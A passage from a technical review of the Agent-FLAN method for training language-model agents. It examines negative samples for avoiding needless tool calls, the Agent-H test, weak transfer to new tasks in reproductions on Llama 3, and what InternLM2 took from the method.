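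The savings in tokens are much clearer. Halving the instruct data, which gives practice with formats, removed 8.9 million tokens, so the full set must have had about 17.8 million, almost half the total. By the same arithmetic, reducing the retrieval and understanding data to their final weights would save less than 3 million. So most of the weighted mixture's 19.2 million token savings probably came from cutting the instruct data, which isn't part of the published ratio. The model did at least as well without most of that data, which fits the team's view that formats are quick to learn.

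Adding more data of the same kind also helped less and less. When the team trained on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the Agent-FLAN data, the first 25% produced the largest gain on HotpotQA.

### When the right answer is not a tool call

None of these changes directly teaches a model when to leave its tools alone. Chen and colleagues sorted requests by whether the model has tools and whether the user wants something that requires them:

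| | User wants ordinary conversation | User wants something that requires a tool |
|---|---|---|
| No tools offered | Already in the training data | Missing |
| Tools offered | Missing | Already in the training data |

In the existing data, the model saw tools only when it was supposed to call them, so it could learn to call a tool whenever it was given a list of them. To fill the two gaps, the team added negative samples, which are training examples whose right answer is an ordinary reply without a tool call.

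Agent-FLAN took 761 user requests from ToolBench and had GPT-3.5 answer them without any information about tools. It then attached irrelevant tools to half of the requests and kept GPT-3.5's replies as the right answers. In one example without tools, a blogger wants recent prices for a cryptocurrency. The reply explains that the model has no live data and suggests two websites. In an example with irrelevant tools, someone planning a company event asks for current coupons, but the model only has tools that find recipes and convert weights. The right answer is again to say that the model can't look this up and suggest where to search.

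The user in the coupon example asks for live information that none of the available tools can provide, so the example doesn't quite represent ordinary conversation when tools are available, as it is meant to. The same is probably true of most of the negative samples with tools attached, since all 761 requests come from ToolBench. These samples usefully teach a model to turn down unsuitable tools, but they give it little practice at requests that need no tool, such as writing a birthday message when a weather tool is available.

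### Agent-H and its blind spots

To measure the effect, the team built a test called Agent-H from 1,845 examples in glaive-function-calling-v2, a public data set of conversations with and without tool calls. It looks at the examples whose right answer is a plain reply and searches the model's output for certain phrases. "Thought:" and "Action:" count as ReAct-style errors, while phrases such as "I will use" and "I need to call" count as general ones. Each error rate, H, is the number of such errors divided by the number of examples that call for a plain reply. The version of the paper published at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference gives the overall score as:

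Agent-H score = 0.5 × ((1 − H_ReAct) + (1 − H_General))

A perfect score is 1, or 100 when written as a percentage. The results for Llama2-7B were:

| Training | ReAct-style errors | General errors | Agent-H score | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Llama 2 | 21.7% | 21.0% | 78.7 | 27.4 |
| AgentTuning | 18.1% | 14.0% | 83.9 | 61.8 |
| Agent-FLAN without negative samples | 15.6% | 13.5% | 84.5 (as printed) | 66.3 |
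| Agent-FLAN | 9.9% | 11.9% | 89.1 | 66.0 |

The negative samples used only 761 requests, about 3% as many as the agent examples, but they cut ReAct-style errors by more than a third, from 15.6% to 9.9%. General errors fell much less, from 13.5% to 11.9%. The T-Eval score dropped by only 0.3 points, so the samples apparently did little harm to the model's tool use.

The printed score of 84.5 is almost certainly a mistake, because error rates of 15.6% and 13.5% give 0.5 × (84.4 + 86.5), or about 85.5. The gain from negative samples is then about 3.6 points instead of the 4.6 calculated from the printed scores. AgentTuning's score is also inconsistent, at 83.9 here and 84.5 in the paper's main results, and the formula supports the lower figure.

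Agent-H is a rough measure. It would count the good answer "I will use metric units" as an error, but could miss an unwanted call written in bare JSON. It also doesn't check tool names, so it can't detect calls to functions that don't exist, which was one of the problems that prompted the work.

The larger gap is that Agent-H only counts errors where a plain reply is right, so a model that never called a tool could score 100. This matters especially for negative samples, because training a model to say that it has no live data might make it say so even when it has a suitable tool. T-Eval does little to rule this out, since it prompts the model directly for the next step or call, which gives the model little reason to decline.

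*WTU-EVAL* tests models on tasks that need a tool and tasks that don't. The models answer questions with and without access to tools, and when they have access, they must judge whether the task requires one. Some prompts include one example that uses a tool and one that doesn't, which gives the model a hint similar to Agent-FLAN's negative samples without further training. Running Agent-FLAN on this kind of test would show whether it had become better at deciding when to call tools or just more reluctant to call them. Agent-H is harder for others to repeat because the project's code page links to the training data and the 7B model but not to the test.

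### Another use of negative samples

In *NAT*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) use "negative samples" to mean trajectories in which an agent got the wrong final answer. Developers usually throw these away, but NAT keeps them. Each training request gets an added sentence that asks for a correct or an incorrect solution, depending on how the trajectory ended. After training, every request includes the sentence asking for a correct solution.

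On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, a Llama 2 7B model trained on 2,000 successful trajectories got 35.6% right. Adding 10,000 labelled failures raised this to 46.9%, but incorrect tool calls also rose from 3.6% to 7.9%. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model had learned both better reasoning and some mistakes from the failures. Without labels, the same failures led to more incorrect calls (10.5%) and lower accuracy (44.4%). Lower-quality failures, generated by a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B model instead of GPT-3.5, reduced accuracy to 33.0%, below the result with no failures.

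Agent-FLAN's negative samples carry less of this risk because the model should imitate their answers. They teach the model when not to call a tool, whereas NAT is meant to draw useful reasoning from unsuccessful calls.

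## Did the gains carry over to new tasks and to InternLM2?

The main test of Agent-FLAN used held-out tasks, from environments not in the fine-tuning data. Llama2-7B averaged 41.7 across five held-out benchmarks with Agent-FLAN and 38.2 with Chen and colleagues' re-implementation of AgentTuning.

Two of the benchmarks are new here. SciWorld is a simulated laboratory where an agent does science experiments by typing commands, and WebArena has tasks on realistic websites.

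| Model | HotpotQA | SciWorld | WebArena | T-Eval | Agent-H | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 22.6 | 5.9 | 1.2 | 27.4 | 78.7 | 27.2 |
| AgentLM-7B | 22.3 | 13.7 | 0.7 | 41.4 | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| AgentTuning, re-implemented | 25.4 | 16.8 | 2.7 | 61.8 | 84.5 | 38.2 |
| Agent-FLAN | 28.5 | 20.0 | 4.7 | 66.0 | 89.1 | 41.7 |
| *Agent-FLAN's gain over the re-implementation* | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
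| GPT-3.5 | 37.4 | 21.2 | 4.6 | 84.0 | 92.1 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4 | 52.1 | 36.4 | 6.3 | 86.4 | 94.2 | 55.1 |

The re-implementation is a fairer comparison than AgentLM-7B because it had the same amount of training data as Agent-FLAN. Training on agent data in the older way, as the re-implementation did, accounts for 11 of the 14.5 points that Agent-FLAN gained over Llama2-7B.

Agent-FLAN did better than the re-implementation on all five benchmarks, but its two largest gains were on the team's own tests, T-Eval and Agent-H. Its training data resembles both tests. The mean gain on the other three was about 2.8 points.

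That is still a real improvement if it holds up, but the team reports only one score per model. The SciWorld score rose by about a fifth and came close to GPT-3.5's. On WebArena's 812 tasks, the scores correspond to 38 completed by Agent-FLAN, 22 by the re-implementation and 37 by GPT-3.5, so Agent-FLAN still failed more than 95% of the tasks.

### Larger models and general abilities

The team also trained the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2. Scores rose with model size, and Agent-FLAN continued to outscore ordinary ReAct training. However, this test used only HotpotQA, so it doesn't show how size affects an agent doing experiments or using websites.

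Fine-tuning on agent tasks could also make a model worse at other things. To check this, the team compared models trained on general data alone with models also trained on the Agent-FLAN data. It tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects; GSM8K, a maths test; and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

| Llama 2 size | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 50.0 → 49.7 | 21.9 → 22.1 | 15.1 → 15.5 |
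| 13B | 54.7 → 55.8 | 34.8 → 35.2 | 15.2 → 15.8 |
| 70B | 68.0 → 68.5 | 64.5 → 64.6 | 32.1 → 32.9 |

The team concluded that agent data also improves general abilities. Eight of the nine changes are positive, but they are tiny. One HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 points, so each change in that column amounts to about one problem. The results are better evidence that the agent data did no noticeable harm than that it helped.

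### A much worse result on Llama 3

Fu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRefine*, reproduced Agent-FLAN on Llama-3-8B, a newer Meta model, and got much less favorable results. They were testing their own method, AgentRefine, which trains on invented tasks where the agent makes mistakes and then corrects them after reading the environment's response. The training loss leaves out the mistaken turns, so the model learns only from correct steps, including the corrections.

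Of the five environments in their tests, only ALFWorld (text-based household tasks) is held-in for Agent-FLAN. The other four are held-out: BabyAI (a robot following instructions), SciWorld, PDDL (strategy games) and Jericho (text adventures). The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | ALFWorld | BabyAI | SciWorld | PDDL | Jericho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.4 | 45.5 | 7.8 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
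| Agent-FLAN | 67.2 | 25.0 | 1.1 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| Agent-FLAN without ALFWorld data | 1.5 | 32.1 | 2.2 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| AgentRefine | 44.8 | 37.5 | 14.4 | 16.6 | 10.0 |

Agent-FLAN completed two thirds of the ALFWorld tasks but only one of the 90 SciWorld tasks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat model with no added agent training, completed seven of the SciWorld tasks. Agent-FLAN's low SciWorld score probably wasn't bad luck, since it completed an average of 1.2% of the tasks in ten more runs with random sampling.

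The third row is the strongest evidence against the gains carrying over to new tasks. When Fu and colleagues removed the ALFWorld examples, only 672 of 34,440, and retrained the model, its success rate on ALFWorld's simulated household tasks fell from 67.2% to 1.5%. The model had learned almost nothing it could use on those tasks from the rest of the Agent-FLAN data, which included tens of thousands of tool calls.

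Agent-FLAN also did worse than Llama-3-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, answering 24.6% of 300 questions correctly, compared with 29.3%. Yet HotpotQA was one of the benchmarks on which Chen and colleagues had reported a gain.

### Changing the wording of a command

To test whether the models had memorized ALFWorld's commands, Fu and colleagues reworded the commands without changing their meaning. The instructions included the new wording, and the models had to use it. In one version, "take {object} from {place}" became "from {place} take {object}".

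| Change | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Agent-FLAN | AgentRefine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 67.2 | 44.8 |
| "with" becomes "using" in the clean, cool and heat commands | 23.1 | 21.6 | 50.0 |
| "go to" becomes "move to" | 24.6 | 51.4 | 51.5 |
| "take … from …" becomes "from … take …" | 17.9 | 27.6 | 54.5 |
| No space between an item's name and number | 17.9 | 52.2 | 45.5 |

Reordering the "take" command cut Agent-FLAN's success from 67.2% to 27.6%. In one example, the model output the old command to pick up a tomato, the environment returned a message that nothing had happened, and the model repeated the command. It had evidently learned the exact words and gave too little weight to the instructions and the environment's message.

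The paper gives Agent-FLAN's average as 36.9%, but this includes the original score and the score of the model retrained without ALFWorld data. Over the four changes in wording alone, Agent-FLAN averages 38.2%, compared with 20.9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 50.4% for AgentRefine. So Agent-FLAN's training still helped with reworded household tasks, but much less than the original score suggests.

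### How fair was the comparison?

Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3, which has had no chat training, so the score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct doesn't show how the model performed before Agent-FLAN training. The Instruct version has had extensive chat training, followed by reinforcement learning. Fu and colleagues also adjusted the example prompts using the Instruct model, which may have given it a small advantage.

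Unlike the original Agent-FLAN, the reproduction didn't start from a chat model. It also seems to leave out the ShareGPT conversations that made up half of the original training data. Fu's team tested adding ShareGPT separately and found that it improved results on held-out tasks, so their main figures apparently come from agent data alone. Training without general conversation could easily have made the reproduced model more rigid than Agent-FLAN's designers intended.

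The test also used the ReAct format, while most of Agent-FLAN's agent data is conversational. This probably matters less, because the model did well enough with ReAct on ALFWorld.

AgentRefine started from the same base model and still did much better on SciWorld, so these differences can't fully explain the gap. The rewording and data-removal tests are stronger evidence because they compare Agent-FLAN with itself. But both teams had a reason to favor their own method, and both ran the competing method themselves. An independent test of the full Agent-FLAN recipe, starting from a chat model, would be more convincing than either paper's comparison.

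Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, don't quite provide one. They list an overall score of 47.1 for Agent-FLAN across nine tasks, against 52.7 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but five of the Agent-FLAN scores are identical to those in the *AgentRefine* paper and were almost certainly copied. The other four are new:

| Task | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Agent-FLAN |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (held-in) | 57.8 | 61.3 |
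| Maze | 52.0 | 44.0 |
| Looking up information with tools | 76.1 | 45.7 |
| Editing to-do lists and spreadsheets | 41.6 | 26.8 |

The results on the two tool tasks are especially bad for Agent-FLAN, which mainly trains models to call tools. They suggest that what the model learned may not carry over well even to a new set of tools, though the same caution about the Instruct model applies here.

### Is weak transfer peculiar to Agent-FLAN?

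The gains did not carry over. AgentRefine, designed to transfer better, also had trouble beating a well-trained chat model. Its 70B version scored below Llama-3-70B-Instruct on four of the five tasks and tied on the other.

Xia and colleagues found the same problem when they fine-tuned a model on one environment at a time. Training on ALFWorld raised the ALFWorld score by 36.5 points but lowered the scores on SciWorld by 33.2 and on WebShop, an online shopping simulator, by 8.4. All six scores on environments a model had not been trained on fell. The team instead left the agent unchanged and trained a second model to choose the best of its five attempts at each task. This raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's overall score from 52.7 to 61.5, but required running each task five times.

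Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably avoid the problem either. It rewards the model for succeeding at tasks instead of training it to copy recorded trajectories. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct preparatory training, then used reinforcement learning in one of four environments and tested the model in the others. Training on ALFWorld raised its success rate there from 21.9% to 82.5%, but its success rate on SciWorld fell from 18.0% to 10.0%. Whichever environment the model trained in, its scores fell in all three others.

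Training on ALFWorld transferred worst of the four environments. Its descriptions average about 1,600 characters, compared with about 3,100 in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Liu and colleagues suspected that simple descriptions let a model succeed without learning to pick out relevant details. Four environments are too few to establish this, but the researchers also tried adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the descriptions during training. In the same setup, this improved results in other environments by 33% for models trained on WebShop and by 6–7% for those trained on ALFWorld or Sokoban.

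Writing out reasoning also helped with new tasks. A model trained on ALFWorld without writing out its thoughts completed 1.0% of WebShop tasks, compared with 30.5% for one that did write them out. This partly supports Agent-FLAN's decision to give reasoning the most weight, although the training method was different.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on simple map searches and calculations, then changed the requests, tools or responses. Both kinds of training left the model vulnerable to these changes, but fine-tuning was generally worse. When a tool kept its familiar name but its new description said not to use it, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell 50.4 points below its normal level. The untrained model's accuracy fell 29.8 points, though it may have had less accuracy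 to lose.

Fine-tuning also made the model worse at declining tasks it could not complete. When a necessary tool had failed and there was no alternative, the model correctly declined 12.2% of the time before fine-tuning and 0.2% after. The model trained with reinforcement learning often identified the error but still made up an answer.

Lv and colleagues then altered 30% of the fine-tuning data by renaming tools, adding unexpected responses and including tasks that the model should abandon. The 50.4-point drop shrank to 4.1, and correct refusals rose to 99.6%. The examples of impossible tasks alone raised refusals to 99.2%, which supports the idea behind Agent-FLAN's negative samples. But the altered training data and the tests both include messages that redirect the model to another tool and errors with no way around them, so these figures may overstate how well the model would handle surprises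 unlike those in training.

Weak transfer is therefore a common result of training on a narrow range of environments. These studies make it doubtful that rewriting the data is enough to produce a general agent. They don't contradict the finding that Agent-FLAN's version of the data works better than plain ReAct trajectories, because none of them compares Agent-FLAN with AgentTuning.

### What InternLM2 adopted

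Shanghai AI Laboratory released the InternLM2 models in January 2024, two months before the Agent-FLAN paper came out, so the InternLM2 team must have used the method, or an early form of it, before publishing the details.

The team says it put its agent data into chat form and split it by ability, as in Agent-FLAN. It doesn't mention negative samples or give the weights for each ability, so it's unclear how closely the training followed the published method. Agent data was also only part of a fine-tuning set of 10 million examples. All 24,703 of Agent-FLAN's agent examples would make up about 0.25% of a set that size.

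InternLM2 also has a chat format designed for tools. Chat formats normally label each message with a role, such as user or assistant. The team added an "environment" role so that the model can distinguish a tool's response from a user's message. Two special markers show whether the model is calling an external plugin or the code interpreter, which runs Python. The same format can handle ordinary conversation, plugins and code.

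For the code interpreter, the team trained InternLM2 to alternate between reasoning and code when solving maths problems. The team built the training data in several rounds, concentrating on hard examples. Because this work was separate from Agent-FLAN, InternLM2's results with code are harder to credit to any one method.

### InternLM2's scores on tool use

The team tested InternLM2 on T-Eval and CIBench, another of its own benchmarks. In CIBench, a model works through a series of connected data-analysis tasks in an interactive notebook, using common Python packages such as Pandas and PyTorch. The scores below are averages of the English and Chinese versions. "Before RL" means after fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model learns to produce answers that people prefer.

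| Model | T-Eval | CIBench |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Chat-7B, before RL | 65.5 | 39.9 |
| InternLM2-Chat-7B | 65.8 | 48.9 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 63.0 | 23.2 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 59.3 | 38.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 39.0 | 42.8 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 37.2 | 11.4 |
| InternLM2-Chat-20B, before RL | 64.4 | 46.4 |
| InternLM2-Chat-20B | 64.3 | 55.4 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 66.2 | 47.8 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 65.4 | 53.8 |

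InternLM2-Chat-7B had the best T-Eval score among models of about its size. The 20B model scored slightly lower than the 7B one and also lower than Qwen-14B-Chat.

Reinforcement learning hardly changed InternLM2's T-Eval scores, so the models must have acquired their ability on that test earlier, possibly in part from the Agent-FLAN data. On CIBench, reinforcement learning raised the scores of both the 7B and 20B models by 9.0 points. Before that, the 7B model was behind Mistral and the 20B model was behind both 14B Qwen models, so fine-tuning on agent data alone can't explain InternLM2's lead on CIBench.

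The T-Eval result doesn't isolate Agent-FLAN's effect either, because InternLM2 differs from its competitors in its original training data, its 10 million fine-tuning examples and much else. To measure Agent-FLAN's contribution, the team would have had to train a second InternLM2 with the same agent data left in the ReAct format. The team reports no such experiment in its account of tool use.

Earlier T-Eval scores can't fill this gap, because the test data or setup had probably changed by the time the InternLM2 team reported its results. InternLM2-Chat-7B's English score of 66.1 therefore can't be reliably compared with the 45.8 that InternLM-7B got in December 2023, or with the 66.0 that Llama2-7B got after Agent-FLAN training. The InternLM2 team reports an English score of 37.5 for Llama2-7B-Chat, while the original T-Eval paper reports 27.4 for Llama2-7B. ChatGLM3-6B also rose, from 51.4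 to 62.3, but Qwen-7B fell from 59.5 to 57.5. Because the scores didn't all move in the same direction, there is no simple way to convert one set into the other.
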